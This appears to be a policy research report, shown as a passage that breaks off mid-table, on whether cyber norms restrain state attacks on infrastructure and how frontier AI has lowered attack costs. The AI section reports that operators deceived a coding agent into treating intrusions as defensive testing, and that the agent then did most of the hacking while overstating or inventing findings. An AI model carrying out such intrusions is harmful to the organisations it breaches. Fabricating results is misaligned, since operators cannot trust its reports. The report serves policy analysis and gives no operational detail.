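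Most likely, American pressure and Xi's reforms started the decline, and the pledge helped keep the number of break-ins low for a year or two. The pledge's contribution is the least certain part of this explanation. Investigators could learn more by counting the break-ins from 2013 to 2018 again, using everything victims have discovered since, and sorting them by the agency responsible. The American and Chinese governments hold most of the information about who ordered the thefts and who benefited, and neither has published it.

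### How the presidents spoke of spying in 2026

In May 2026 Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing and told reporters on the flight home that they had discussed hacking. Trump said Xi had raised American attacks on China, and Trump added, "what they do, we do too." He also said "We spy like hell on them too", according to Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026). When a reporter asked about Chinese access to American power and water systems, Trump said it was "very possible" but that he would like to see it.

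These remarks did not withdraw the 2015 promise, which had never covered ordinary spying. But Obama had insisted that some hacking was legitimate and some was theft, and that the United States did only the first kind. Trump made no such distinction in the remarks that Defense One quotes. *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, interprets the comments as conceding that the two countries behave alike. That candour may make talks easier, because neither side has to pretend, but it also makes it harder to accuse China of anything in particular.

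CSIS reports that in December 2025 the US administration paused plans to sanction China over Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign that may have exposed nearly every American's phone data, because officials worried that sanctions would harm a trade deal. Salt Typhoon looks like national security espionage, so it probably did not breach the 2015 pledge, but Beijing could see that the United States had put the trade deal ahead of sanctions for hacking.

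### The promise and the penalty

The 2015 promise was easy to make because it was narrow. Obama said that the United States did not steal for commercial gain, and China had always denied doing it, so neither had to admit anything or abandon a capability it openly claimed. Because the promise covered only commercial theft, Washington also had a fitting punishment in sanctions, which can take away the profit from a stolen design but are less likely to deter an army from preparing for war.

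A threat of this kind works only if the other side can avoid the penalty by behaving better. That was roughly the case in September 2015, when Washington was preparing sanctions and Obama held them back after Xi made the promise. The tariffs of 2018 punished a long list of Chinese trade practices, so less hacking alone would probably not have removed them. By December 2025 the United States was holding back sanctions for the sake of trade while the intruders were still active, so China again had little to gain by hacking less.

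Even in 2015 the Americans had no agreed way to check what China was doing. They relied on their intelligence agencies and on companies such as FireEye, which could count break-ins but often could not tell the intruders' purpose. With this evidence the Americans could notice a large change but could not have proved a small breach, and Obama had said he would impose sanctions only with proof.

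## How the norm against attacking critical infrastructure has fared

Under norm (f), states should not unlawfully and intentionally damage critical infrastructure or impair its services. Compliance should be easier to check than compliance with the 2015 pledge on commercial theft, because a blackout is easier to notice than a stolen price list. The UN experts wrote the norm for peacetime, and it does not clearly cover pre-positioning, in which a state gains access to infrastructure networks so that it can disrupt them later.

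### Stuxnet, before there was a norm

Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz in Iran while showing their operators normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that it ruined about 1,000 centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. David Sanger reported in the New York Times in 2012 that the United States and Israel were responsible, which neither government has officially confirmed. Iran built up its own hacking forces in the years after the attack. American officials blamed Iran for wiping computers at Aramco in 2012 and for knocking American banks' websites offline, though Iran was also angry about economic sanctions at the time.

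The norm might not have covered Stuxnet, since an enrichment plant hardly provides a service to the public. But with Stuxnet, one of the norm's main sponsors had reportedly already sabotaged another country's industrial equipment in peacetime.

### The Ukrainian blackouts and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015, six months after the experts agreed on the norm, intruders cut the power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. They had been inside the companies' networks for at least half a year. They took over the operators' screens, opened circuit breakers, wiped computers and flooded a call centre so that customers could not report the outage. Crews restored power within hours by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand.

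A second attack, on 17 December 2016, cut roughly a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for about an hour. This time the malware itself sent the commands to the breakers. Researchers at Dragos, an industrial security company, later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective equipment. The attempt failed, but it could have caused lasting damage when engineers restored the power.

In June 2017 hackers planted malware called NotPetya in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It copied itself between computers, scrambling data beyond recovery. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and hospitals, then spread abroad and crippled companies such as the shipping line Maersk. American officials put the total damage at about $10 billion. Because the norm covers only intentional damage, the attackers' government could have said that it never meant to harm anyone outside Ukraine.

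Russia could also have argued in its defence that the law of war applied instead of the peacetime norm, because there had been fighting in eastern Ukraine since 2014. But that would have meant admitting that it was a party to the war, and Russia denied taking part in either the fighting or the hacking.

### Volt Typhoon

In May 2023 Microsoft and the security agencies of five countries exposed a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon. American agencies reported in 2024 that the group had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, and had kept access to some for at least five years. It mostly used administration tools already installed on the victims' machines, which made it hard to detect. The Washington Post's *Water systems are ripe for cyberattacks, experts warn after suspected Iranian hacks* (2026) describes a hack of a water system in Guam that Microsoft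 found in late 2022 and American intelligence traced to China.

The agencies inferred the group's purpose from its choice of targets, many of which had little worth spying on. American officials believe China wants to be able to cause disruption in a conflict, for example over Taiwan. China denies involvement, although the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the campaign at a private meeting in Geneva.

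Nobody has shown that Volt Typhoon damaged anything, so the norm as worded barely covers the intrusions that worry American officials most. The United States has its own reasons not to extend the norm to such intrusions. The New York Times reported in 2019 that American operators had placed code inside Russia's power grid, and the war on Iran showed how useful early access can be.

### The 2026 war on Iran

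The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Israel already had access to Iranian traffic and security cameras, and RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* describes how this helped it locate and kill Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Disrupted mobile phone towers nearby kept warnings from reaching his guards. The American military said its own cyber operations had disrupted Iranian communications and sensors. However, neither side had carried out a significant destructive cyberattack early in the war, according to *The role of cyber operations in the conflict between Israel-U.S. and Iran* (Codreanu, 2026).

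In March, Iranian hackers wiped data at Stryker, an American medical equipment maker. In April, several American agencies warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were attacking programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. The agencies assessed that the hackers aimed "to cause disruptive effects", according to Security Boulevard's *Iranian Attackers Are Targeting U.S. Energy, Water Systems, Federal Agencies Say* (2026). On 22 July, CISA (2026), the American cyber defence agency, said the campaign had disrupted water, energy and government facilities and cost some of them money.

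A larger wave of attacks began four days later. In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the pump at the water treatment plant stopped, and workers took a couple of hours to restore the flow by hand. A county near Atlanta briefly told residents to boil their water. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, quotes the head of Dragos, who could not recall so many targets suffering operational effects at once. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* counts at least 12 states and 100 municipalities.

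The attackers needed little skill. They looked for controllers connected to the open internet, often with the factory password still in place. Quick manual repairs kept the harm small.

American investigators' preliminary view was that Iran was probably responsible for the attacks on Minnesota's water systems, according to the Washington Examiner's *Officials say Iran was likely behind cyberattack targeting Minnesota water systems* (2026). But the federal government did not formally accuse anyone in the weeks that followed, and Donald Trump blamed Minnesota's state government. CSIS suggests that Trump may have been protecting negotiations with Iran. It also reports that CyberAv3ngers, which Washington considers a front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, claimed responsibility for the attacks. However, McLaughlin reported on 12 August that no Iranian group had done so.

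Because these attacks took place during a war, humanitarian law is the better standard for judging them. A small town's drinking water is a civilian object, and it is hard to see what military purpose could justify interrupting it. Iran would not be alone in hitting civilian services in wartime. Ukraine's volunteer "IT Army" has repeatedly attacked Russian banks, online pharmacies and food delivery services (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026, *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*).

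The United States has also become more open about such operations. After American forces seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, President Trump said that Caracas had lost power "due to a certain expertise that we have". Lawfare, a publication on national security law, calls the decision to claim credit unprecedented. The exact role of hacking in the raid remains unclear. Even so, Trump's boast about a blackout is hard to reconcile with the norm against impairing public services, which the United States promoted.

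### What followed each breach

| Incident | Public attribution | Penalties and countermoves | Later behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian blackouts, 2015 and 2016 | Ukraine blamed Russia soon after the first; American prosecutors charged Russian officers in 2020 | EU sanctions and American indictments, 2020 | Russian hackers attacked the Ukrainian grid again in 2022 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Britain, the United States and others blamed Russia in February 2018 | American sanctions, 2018; EU sanctions and American indictments, 2020 | No known Russian attack has spread as widely since |
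| Volt Typhoon, exposed 2023 | The United States and four allies blamed China in May 2023 | The FBI removed the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers | Agencies in ten countries warned in April 2026 that Chinese hackers use such hijacked devices at scale |
| Defaced water controllers, 2023 | The United States blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards within weeks | Sanctions on six Iranian officials, 2024; rewards for information | American officials suspect the same group of the 2026 attacks |

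The penalties came slowly, and most of the people penalised were beyond the reach of the governments imposing them. The United States filed charges nearly five years after the first Ukrainian blackout, and the accused officers are unlikely ever to stand trial.

Some of the penalties in the Iranian case were for offences other than the water attacks. On 24 August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned five Iranians for hacking, four of whom prosecutors had charged the week before. Defense One's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that the Treasury's accusations concerned data theft and a stolen cryptocurrency wallet. A $10 million reward offered in September was more closely related to the water attacks, since it sought information on the officer who allegedly controls CyberAv3ngers. The State Department had offered the same sum for the group's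 hackers a year earlier, according to Greig (2026) in *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks*.

At the end of November the security company Palo Alto Networks described a new campaign by the group against American and British water and energy systems. Geller (2026) reports in *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* that the hackers had moved from defacing monitoring computers to sabotaging computers used for safety. The 2024 sanctions were supposed to achieve the opposite.

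Of the breaches of this norm, NotPetya is the most likely to have changed behaviour. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Microsoft observed that it took care to confine its data-wiping software to particular Ukrainian networks. Russia may have feared more accusations and sanctions like those that followed NotPetya. It may also have been exercising ordinary military caution, because NotPetya had damaged companies in Russia too, and an attack that spread through NATO countries could have widened the war. Even so, a Russian attack on the satellite company Viasat on the day of the invasion cut off customers across Europe.

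### The list Biden gave Putin

Joe Biden tried to make the norm more specific at a summit in Geneva in June 2021 by giving Vladimir Putin a list of 16 sectors, including energy, health and communications, that "should be off limits to attack, period." He was responding to a ransomware attack that had shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel supplier, the month before. The US government blamed criminals in Russia, not the Russian government. Biden asked how Putin would feel if someone did the same to Russian pipelines, and said that the United States would respond in kind if Russia violated "these basic norms".

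The political scientist Joseph Nye, writing for Project Syndicate a month later, pointed out that the list matched the sectors the American government already published as critical, though it was new for one president to hand it to another. Critics worried that naming the protected sectors implied that all others were open to attack, and thought Biden should have based the warning on the amount of damage. The list was also so broad, covering commercial buildings and farming as well as power and water, that a threat to retaliate for any attack on those sectors was hard to believe.

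The two presidents agreed that their experts would talk, and for a few months the talks seemed to help. In January 2022 Russia arrested members of REvil, a ransomware gang, at Washington's request, and an American official said that one of them was responsible for the Colonial attack. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and by April a Russian official was complaining that the United States had closed the channel.

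No Russian attack on American infrastructure comparable to the Ukrainian blackouts has become public since the summit, but none had before it either, so this is little evidence that the list worked. In January 2024 hackers calling themselves the Cyber Army of Russia Reborn made a water tank overflow in Muleshoe, Texas. American prosecutors later alleged that Russian military intelligence had founded and funded the group. If they are right, Russia ignored the list when it could do so with little effort and through a proxy.

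### Persistent engagement and tacit limits

US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, had adopted a different approach in 2018, called persistent engagement. It operates continuously in and around rivals' networks to disrupt their hacking before it reaches its target, instead of waiting to punish an attack. During the American elections that November, for example, Cyber Command reportedly cut the internet access of a Russian company that ran online propaganda.

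Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett give the fullest case for the doctrine in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). They argue that because networks are connected, states are always in contact with each other and always have an opportunity to exploit something. Most of what they do is too mild to justify a military response, so threats of retaliation do not deter it, and a state that holds back loses ground. But as each side acts and watches the other's reaction, both learn what the other will tolerate. Limits can form this way without anyone writing them down, much as Cold War spies and submarine crews had some idea of how far they could go.

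The theory fits the fact that the major powers constantly hack each other but have so far avoided anything resembling an armed attack on each other through cyberspace. Jason Healey, an American scholar of cyber conflict, warned in 2019 that the doctrine could have the opposite effect, because rivals might see the American operations as aggression and respond with more of their own. He also noted that there was no agreed way to tell whether the policy was calming the conflict. Nye thinks the approach can help deterrence, but only if it is combined with quiet communication.

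That condition matters because a tacit limit depends on both sides understanding the same signal. A victim that doesn't discover an operation receives no signal, and one that blames the wrong attacker misreads it. Another problem is that if the rule is whatever states do and tolerate, then hiding in a rival's power grid is now close to acceptable, since China and reportedly the United States have both done it. Such a rule may hold for years and still leave both sides able to cause blackouts in the first hours of a crisis.

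### How rare destruction is

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset, begun by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, records hacking between pairs of rival states and sorts it by purpose. The categories include espionage, disruption (such as knocking a website offline) and degradation (damaging the target's systems or data). In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen counted 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. Espionage was the most common purpose and degradation the least common. Since degradation includes wiping office computers, attacks that stop a public service are rarer still.

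The true share of destructive attacks is probably even lower than the recorded share, because victims always notice when their systems stop, while careful espionage may never be recorded. However, some of the recorded espionage may be pre-positioning, in which an intruder gains access to prepare for a later attack.

### Does the norm explain the restraint?

Destructive attacks may be rare because states accept the norm. Russia and Iran usually deny attacks on infrastructure or work through supposed activists, which suggests that they see some disadvantage in openly breaking it. But such attacks were already uncommon in the fifteen years before the UN experts wrote the norm down, and the first publicly confirmed blackout caused by hackers came six months afterwards. An older, unwritten reluctance to harm civilians might explain the earlier restraint, but in that case the written norm would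 have contributed little.

The other explanation is that destructive attacks are hard and rarely worth the effort. Lennart Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) studied Russian operations in Ukraine and found that hackers face a trade-off between speed, intensity and control. The blackouts took long preparation and lasted a few hours, while NotPetya caused enormous damage because it escaped its makers' control. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* similarly says that Iran can deploy missiles much more quickly than high-grade destructive code. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute adds that a state that starts preparing such attacks after a war begins faces an enemy already watching for intruders.

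Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that threatening to cut off electricity, fuel or water is a strong means of coercion, and that states will therefore build AI agents to make such threats. The water attacks of 2026 offer little support for this view. CyberAv3ngers said it wanted the United States to back down, but there is no public sign that the attacks had that effect. They did frighten people, which may have been enough for the attackers.

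How hard attacks are to carry out seems to explain more of the record than the norm does, at least for attacks that cause lasting damage. Difficulty explains less about simple attacks on badly protected utilities. In 2023, when the United States and Iran were not at war, CyberAv3ngers broke into controllers at a Pennsylvania water authority and made them display anti-Israel messages. In 2026, during a war between the two countries, hackers using similarly basic methods stopped pumps. If the same group was responsible, it may have held back in 2023 for political reasons. The norm could have been one of them, but fear of American retaliation would have had the same effect. The group may also have become more skilful by 2026.

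AI that makes attacks easier would help to separate these explanations because it changes the difficulty without changing the norm. If difficulty has been holding states back, destructive attacks in peacetime should become more common, first among governments that have a motive but few experts. If states accept the norm, such attacks should stay rare. A sharp rise would be strong evidence that the norm doesn't restrain states, but continued calm would be weaker evidence that it does, since states might still find such attacks useless or fear retaliation. It would help to compare targets the norm protects with unprotected targets that are equally easy to attack and equally valuable to the attacker.

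Defenders can use the same AI models as attackers to find and fix flaws, but small water utilities are among the least able to benefit. Their controllers may be decades old, the manufacturer has to certify each fix, and some flaws have no fix at all. If easier attacks do lead to more sabotage in peacetime, it will probably appear early at these utilities.

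## What frontier AI has changed in the cost of attack

If states have avoided sabotaging each other's infrastructure largely because it is difficult, it matters how much easier AI has made attacks. Attacks on real victims provide the best evidence, because the attackers had to get past live defences. Searches for unknown flaws in real software provide the next best, followed by tests on simulated networks. Much of this evidence comes from companies that sell AI models.

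### AI in real attacks

In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed "a handful of successful intrusions".

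The operators chose the targets and deceived the model into treating the work as defensive testing. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, including scouting networks, finding and exploiting weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting the stolen data. The operators stepped in at a few points, for instance to approve a break-in or decide what to take. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes.

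The model also made mistakes that a human hacker probably wouldn't. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

A handful of successes in 30 attempts is a modest rate, and nobody knows how the same group would have done without AI. Anthropic could see only what happened on its own service. But the group still broke into important organisations with very little human labour, using mostly ordinary open-source tools.

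Within a year, others were working in much the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One Russian-speaking operation went after more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and its targets and methods fitted state espionage. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole more than 2,100 login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* also describes a lone activist who targeted European political parties, and two Chinese undergraduates whose automated search found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

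Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they do not show what typical misuse looks like. None of the intrusions used Anthropic's strongest models. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, add that the campaigns observed so far relied on familiar weaknesses such as unpatched systems and default passwords. In their view, AI helps attackers exploit such weaknesses faster but does not yet get them into networks whose owners have taken basic security measures.

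### Finding flaws nobody knew about

That limit depends on unknown flaws staying hard to find. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it initially gave only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and would have let an outsider crash machines remotely.

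The improvement over earlier models was abrupt. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it in the evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for these tasks. The ability came with general progress in coding and reasoning, so a developer cannot easily leave it out of a model that is good at writing software.

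Outsiders could not check most of these results at the time, because developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest. Anthropic did hire security contractors to review 198 of the model's reports, and their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases.

Some sceptics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. A June review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), cites their point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. That is a fair objection to treating Anthropic's model as unique, but it should hardly reassure anyone worried about attacks, because it means two companies had reached this level.

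Evidence also comes from outside the AI companies. In July 2026 the security firm Searchlight Cyber used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a flaw in WordPress, software that runs hundreds of millions of websites. The flaw let a stranger take over a site without a password, and was the first of its kind in WordPress's core code in almost a decade.

Attackers can exploit known flaws when victims are slow to install fixes. A published fix shows where the flaw was, but using it to develop an exploit used to take an expert weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox fixes in about 12 hours. It also produced eight exploits from 21 Windows patches, without access to the source code.

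Both experiments simplified the attacker's job. The Firefox test used one component of the browser on its own, and the Windows exploits help only someone who already has a limited account on the machine. A real attacker would also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, tries to measure whether a model can carry out a whole attack. Its best-known test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps in order. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, with a cap on how much text it can process in each.

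The Paris Peace Forum's white paper *Bridging the Evidence Gap on AI Misuse in Cyberspace* (2026) cites an evaluation in which Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the course, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By July 2026, four publicly released models whose developers keep the parameters private had finished it, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Companies have released stronger models since.

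AISI also estimates the length of task that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing about threefold a year. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, and in May AISI could not yet tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

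The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-run real one. Nobody is defending it, the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers made sure that a route for the attack exists. The lack of a penalty matters because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found in March 2026 that the models of the time were fairly easy to detect. AISI's results therefore show that AI can take over a small, weakly defended network by itself once it has a way in. Many real organisations have networks like this, including some of the water utilities that hackers disrupted in 2026.

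### How quickly the ability spreads

A developer that keeps its model's parameters private can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently gives up these controls when it publishes an open-weight model, because anyone can download, run and alter the parameters. Users can also remove any safeguards the developer trained into the model.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and announced that it would publish the weights. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it within a week. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 tasks that required building exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript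 engine, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in about 20. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks. The American models ran with their outer safeguards switched off, so ordinary customers would get less help from them than the testers did.

Open-weight models are clearly behind the frontier, but only by months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

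If open-weight models had continued to lag by six or seven months, one would have been expected to match Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. AISI warns that its past measurements cannot be used to predict whether open-weight developers will reproduce an advance as large as Mythos Preview's. But at the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced working exploits for six Firefox releases from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Only months earlier, Xiao and colleagues had found that Anthropic's models other than Mythos Preview could barely do this kind of work.

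Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that researchers at the security company Dream found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. In June the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, called on organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), writing for Lawfare, interprets this call as an admission that governments can no longer confine these abilities to people with good intentions.

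### Cheaper attacks, more attackers, more attacks at once

These are separate effects, and the evidence for them is not equally good. The evidence that individual steps have become cheap is the strongest.

| Task | Model | Reported cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the WordPress flaw | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | About $25 | Searchlight Cyber |
| Search OpenBSD for flaws | Mythos Preview | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs | Carlini and colleagues |
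| Turn a Windows patch into an exploit | Mythos Preview | About $2,000 per exploit | Xiao and colleagues |
| Turn a public Firefox fix into an exploit | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | About $1,000 per exploit | Epoch AI |
| Make one attempt at "The Last Ones" | Opus 4.6 | About $85 | AISI |
| Make one attempt at "The Last Ones" | DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | AISI |

The lowest figures can be misleading. The single run that found the old OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. An attacker whose model succeeds once in ten attempts pays for about ten attempts per success. DeepSeek V4-Pro also got much less far through the network than the leading models. The prices leave out the people who set up the work and check the results. Even so, Searchlight Cyber says that exploit brokers, who buy and resell such flaws, would pay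 orders of magnitude more than $25 for the one in WordPress.

There is less evidence on whether more people can now attack. The undergraduates and the lone activist are good examples, and Anthropic concluded from 832 accounts it had banned that the most dangerous users stood out for how well they organised AI agents rather than for their technical skill, though organising agents is also a skill. The state operations that Anthropic describes came from China and Russia, which already had many hackers, so they do not show that a government with few experts has become a serious cyber power. Such a case would best test whether the norm or the difficulty of attacking has been restraining states.

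Running more attacks at once mostly helps attackers who are already capable. An operator who spends ten minutes reviewing each hour of the model's work, the slowest pace in Anthropic's example, could in principle supervise six intrusions at once, or fewer if the model keeps inventing results. For a state that wants to pre-position, this may matter more than the price of an exploit. Keeping hidden access to hundreds of networks for years takes a lot of routine labour, and the Russian-speaking operation had already automated part of it. When security software detected its malware, AI agents altered the malware until the software no longer detected it.

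### The defenders' side

Some defenders have already used the same models on a large scale. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both better models and the company's improved methods for directing them and filtering out false alarms.

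Carlini and colleagues expect AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare it with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a standard security tool. A developer can search its own code before release and remove a flaw for every user, whereas an attacker can exploit the flaw only until it is fixed. The researchers also expect that the transition may be "tumultuous". They work for a company that sells these models to defenders.

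The main difficulty for defenders is that finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix. Someone has to confirm the report, then write, test and distribute the fix. Xiao and colleagues note that under Microsoft's automatic patching service, a patch typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's devices. Mythos Preview would have completed all eight of its Windows exploits before the first of those devices received the update. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) reports that attackers began trying to use the WordPress flaw that Searchlight Cyber had found roughly 90 minutes after WordPress released an emergency patch for it.

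In October 2026 a similar race involved much of the web, after researchers working with AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. Together the flaws, known as PHP2Shell, let a stranger take control of a web server. OpenAI said that AI had found them before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Wiz, a security company that helped disclose the flaws, said that AI had also made it substantially easier to turn a decade-old bug into a working exploit (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*).

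PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October, but several security companies had already seen attempts to exploit the flaws by then (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). Website operators around the world hurried to patch, and some took their sites offline first, including the Dutch government's cyber security centre. These shutdowns were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites (Popular AI, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Within days of the patches, researchers revealed another serious PHP2Shell bug that would not get an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*).

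The defenders in that race found the flaws first, and many operators could install a patch within hours or take a website offline while they waited. A water utility can't patch that quickly or shut down while it waits. The Paris Peace Forum treats the balance between attackers and defenders as unsettled, and it probably differs by target. Browsers and large cloud services may well become safer than they were before AI. Industrial controllers and medical devices, whose owners rarely or never patch them, will probably become more exposed. Many of these are in the critical infrastructure that the UN norms are supposed to protect.

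### What the evidence cannot show

No one can yet say how much of the world's hacking involves AI, or how much worse AI has made it. The Paris Peace Forum explains that there is no agreed standard for recording an incident as AI-related. An AI company can see what attackers ask its model to do, but usually not whether the attack worked. A firm that monitors networks or computers can see the intrusion, but not whether a person or a model issued the commands. AI companies can see almost nothing of what attackers ask open-weight models to do, so as these models improve, people will know less about how they are used.

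The white paper cites two industry figures, neither of which shows conclusively what AI has changed. Operations by attackers who use AI rose by about 89% in 2025, and in the fastest intrusions the median time from first access to data theft fell to 72 minutes, about a quarter of what it had been. There is no agreed standard for counting AI-assisted operations, so the first figure may partly reflect investigators looking harder for AI, or attackers using it for trivial jobs such as translating emails. The second could have several causes, including better criminal tools that don't use AI.

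According to the Forum, the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of research on AI risks, treats this gap as a central policy problem. It is hard to measure how effective AI misuse is, how much ability AI adds and what harm results. Governments must either act on incomplete information or wait for data that may take years to collect.

The real cases described here are mostly spying and theft. In them, AI got into networks and moved around inside them, which a saboteur also has to do, but it did not cause a blackout. Damaging a particular power station still requires knowledge of its equipment, and none of these tests measures how much AI helps with that.

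### Assumptions behind the UN norms

The steps expected of governments under the eleven UN norms depend on some unstated assumptions about the cost of attack. These assumptions were reasonable in 2015 but are weaker now.

One assumption behind existing norms was that serious attacks need scarce experts. When only a few governments had them, restraint by those governments could prevent many serious attacks, and a very skilful intrusion was a clue that a state was behind it. Anthropic now says that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible. A government can more plausibly blame its operations on criminals or activists, and a government that is falsely accused will find it harder to prove its innocence. The norm against letting others attack from one's territory also has to cover many more people.

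Investigators have also relied on recognising an attacker's tools, and the norms ask states to curb the spread of malicious ones. The Chinese campaign used programs that ordinary security testers use, and the Russian-speaking operation kept changing its malware. When attackers use a general-purpose model, there are few distinctive tools for investigators to recognise or states to ban. AI companies' records partly make up for this, and Anthropic first noticed the Chinese group through its own. But these records help only while attackers use a company's own service, and other governments may not accept an American company's word as proof.

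The UN procedures for handling an incident depend on how quickly officials respond. Contacts in the UN's directory have 24 hours to reply even to a test email. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the intruders went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The directory can still help governments sort out a misunderstanding afterwards, but it will rarely stop such an attack while it is under way.

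Finally, the norm on reporting vulnerabilities responsibly depends on having time to do so. Anthropic, for example, gives developers up to 135 days before it publishes the details of a flaw. That works if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. When a search costs $25, somebody else may well find it, and the fix can reveal the flaw within hours. Cheaper searches could also make governments less keen to keep zero-days for their own use, because a rival can more easily find the same flaw and use it against them. It is not publicly known whether any government has started to disclose more zero-days for that reason.

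## Restricting access to the most capable models

In 2026, AI companies and the US government responded to the most capable models mainly by limiting who could use them. Unlike norms and treaties, such limits don't need the cooperation of rival states, because a company can turn customers away on its own and its government can order it to turn away more.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
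| February | OpenAI starts giving verified defenders fuller access to its models | Company policy |
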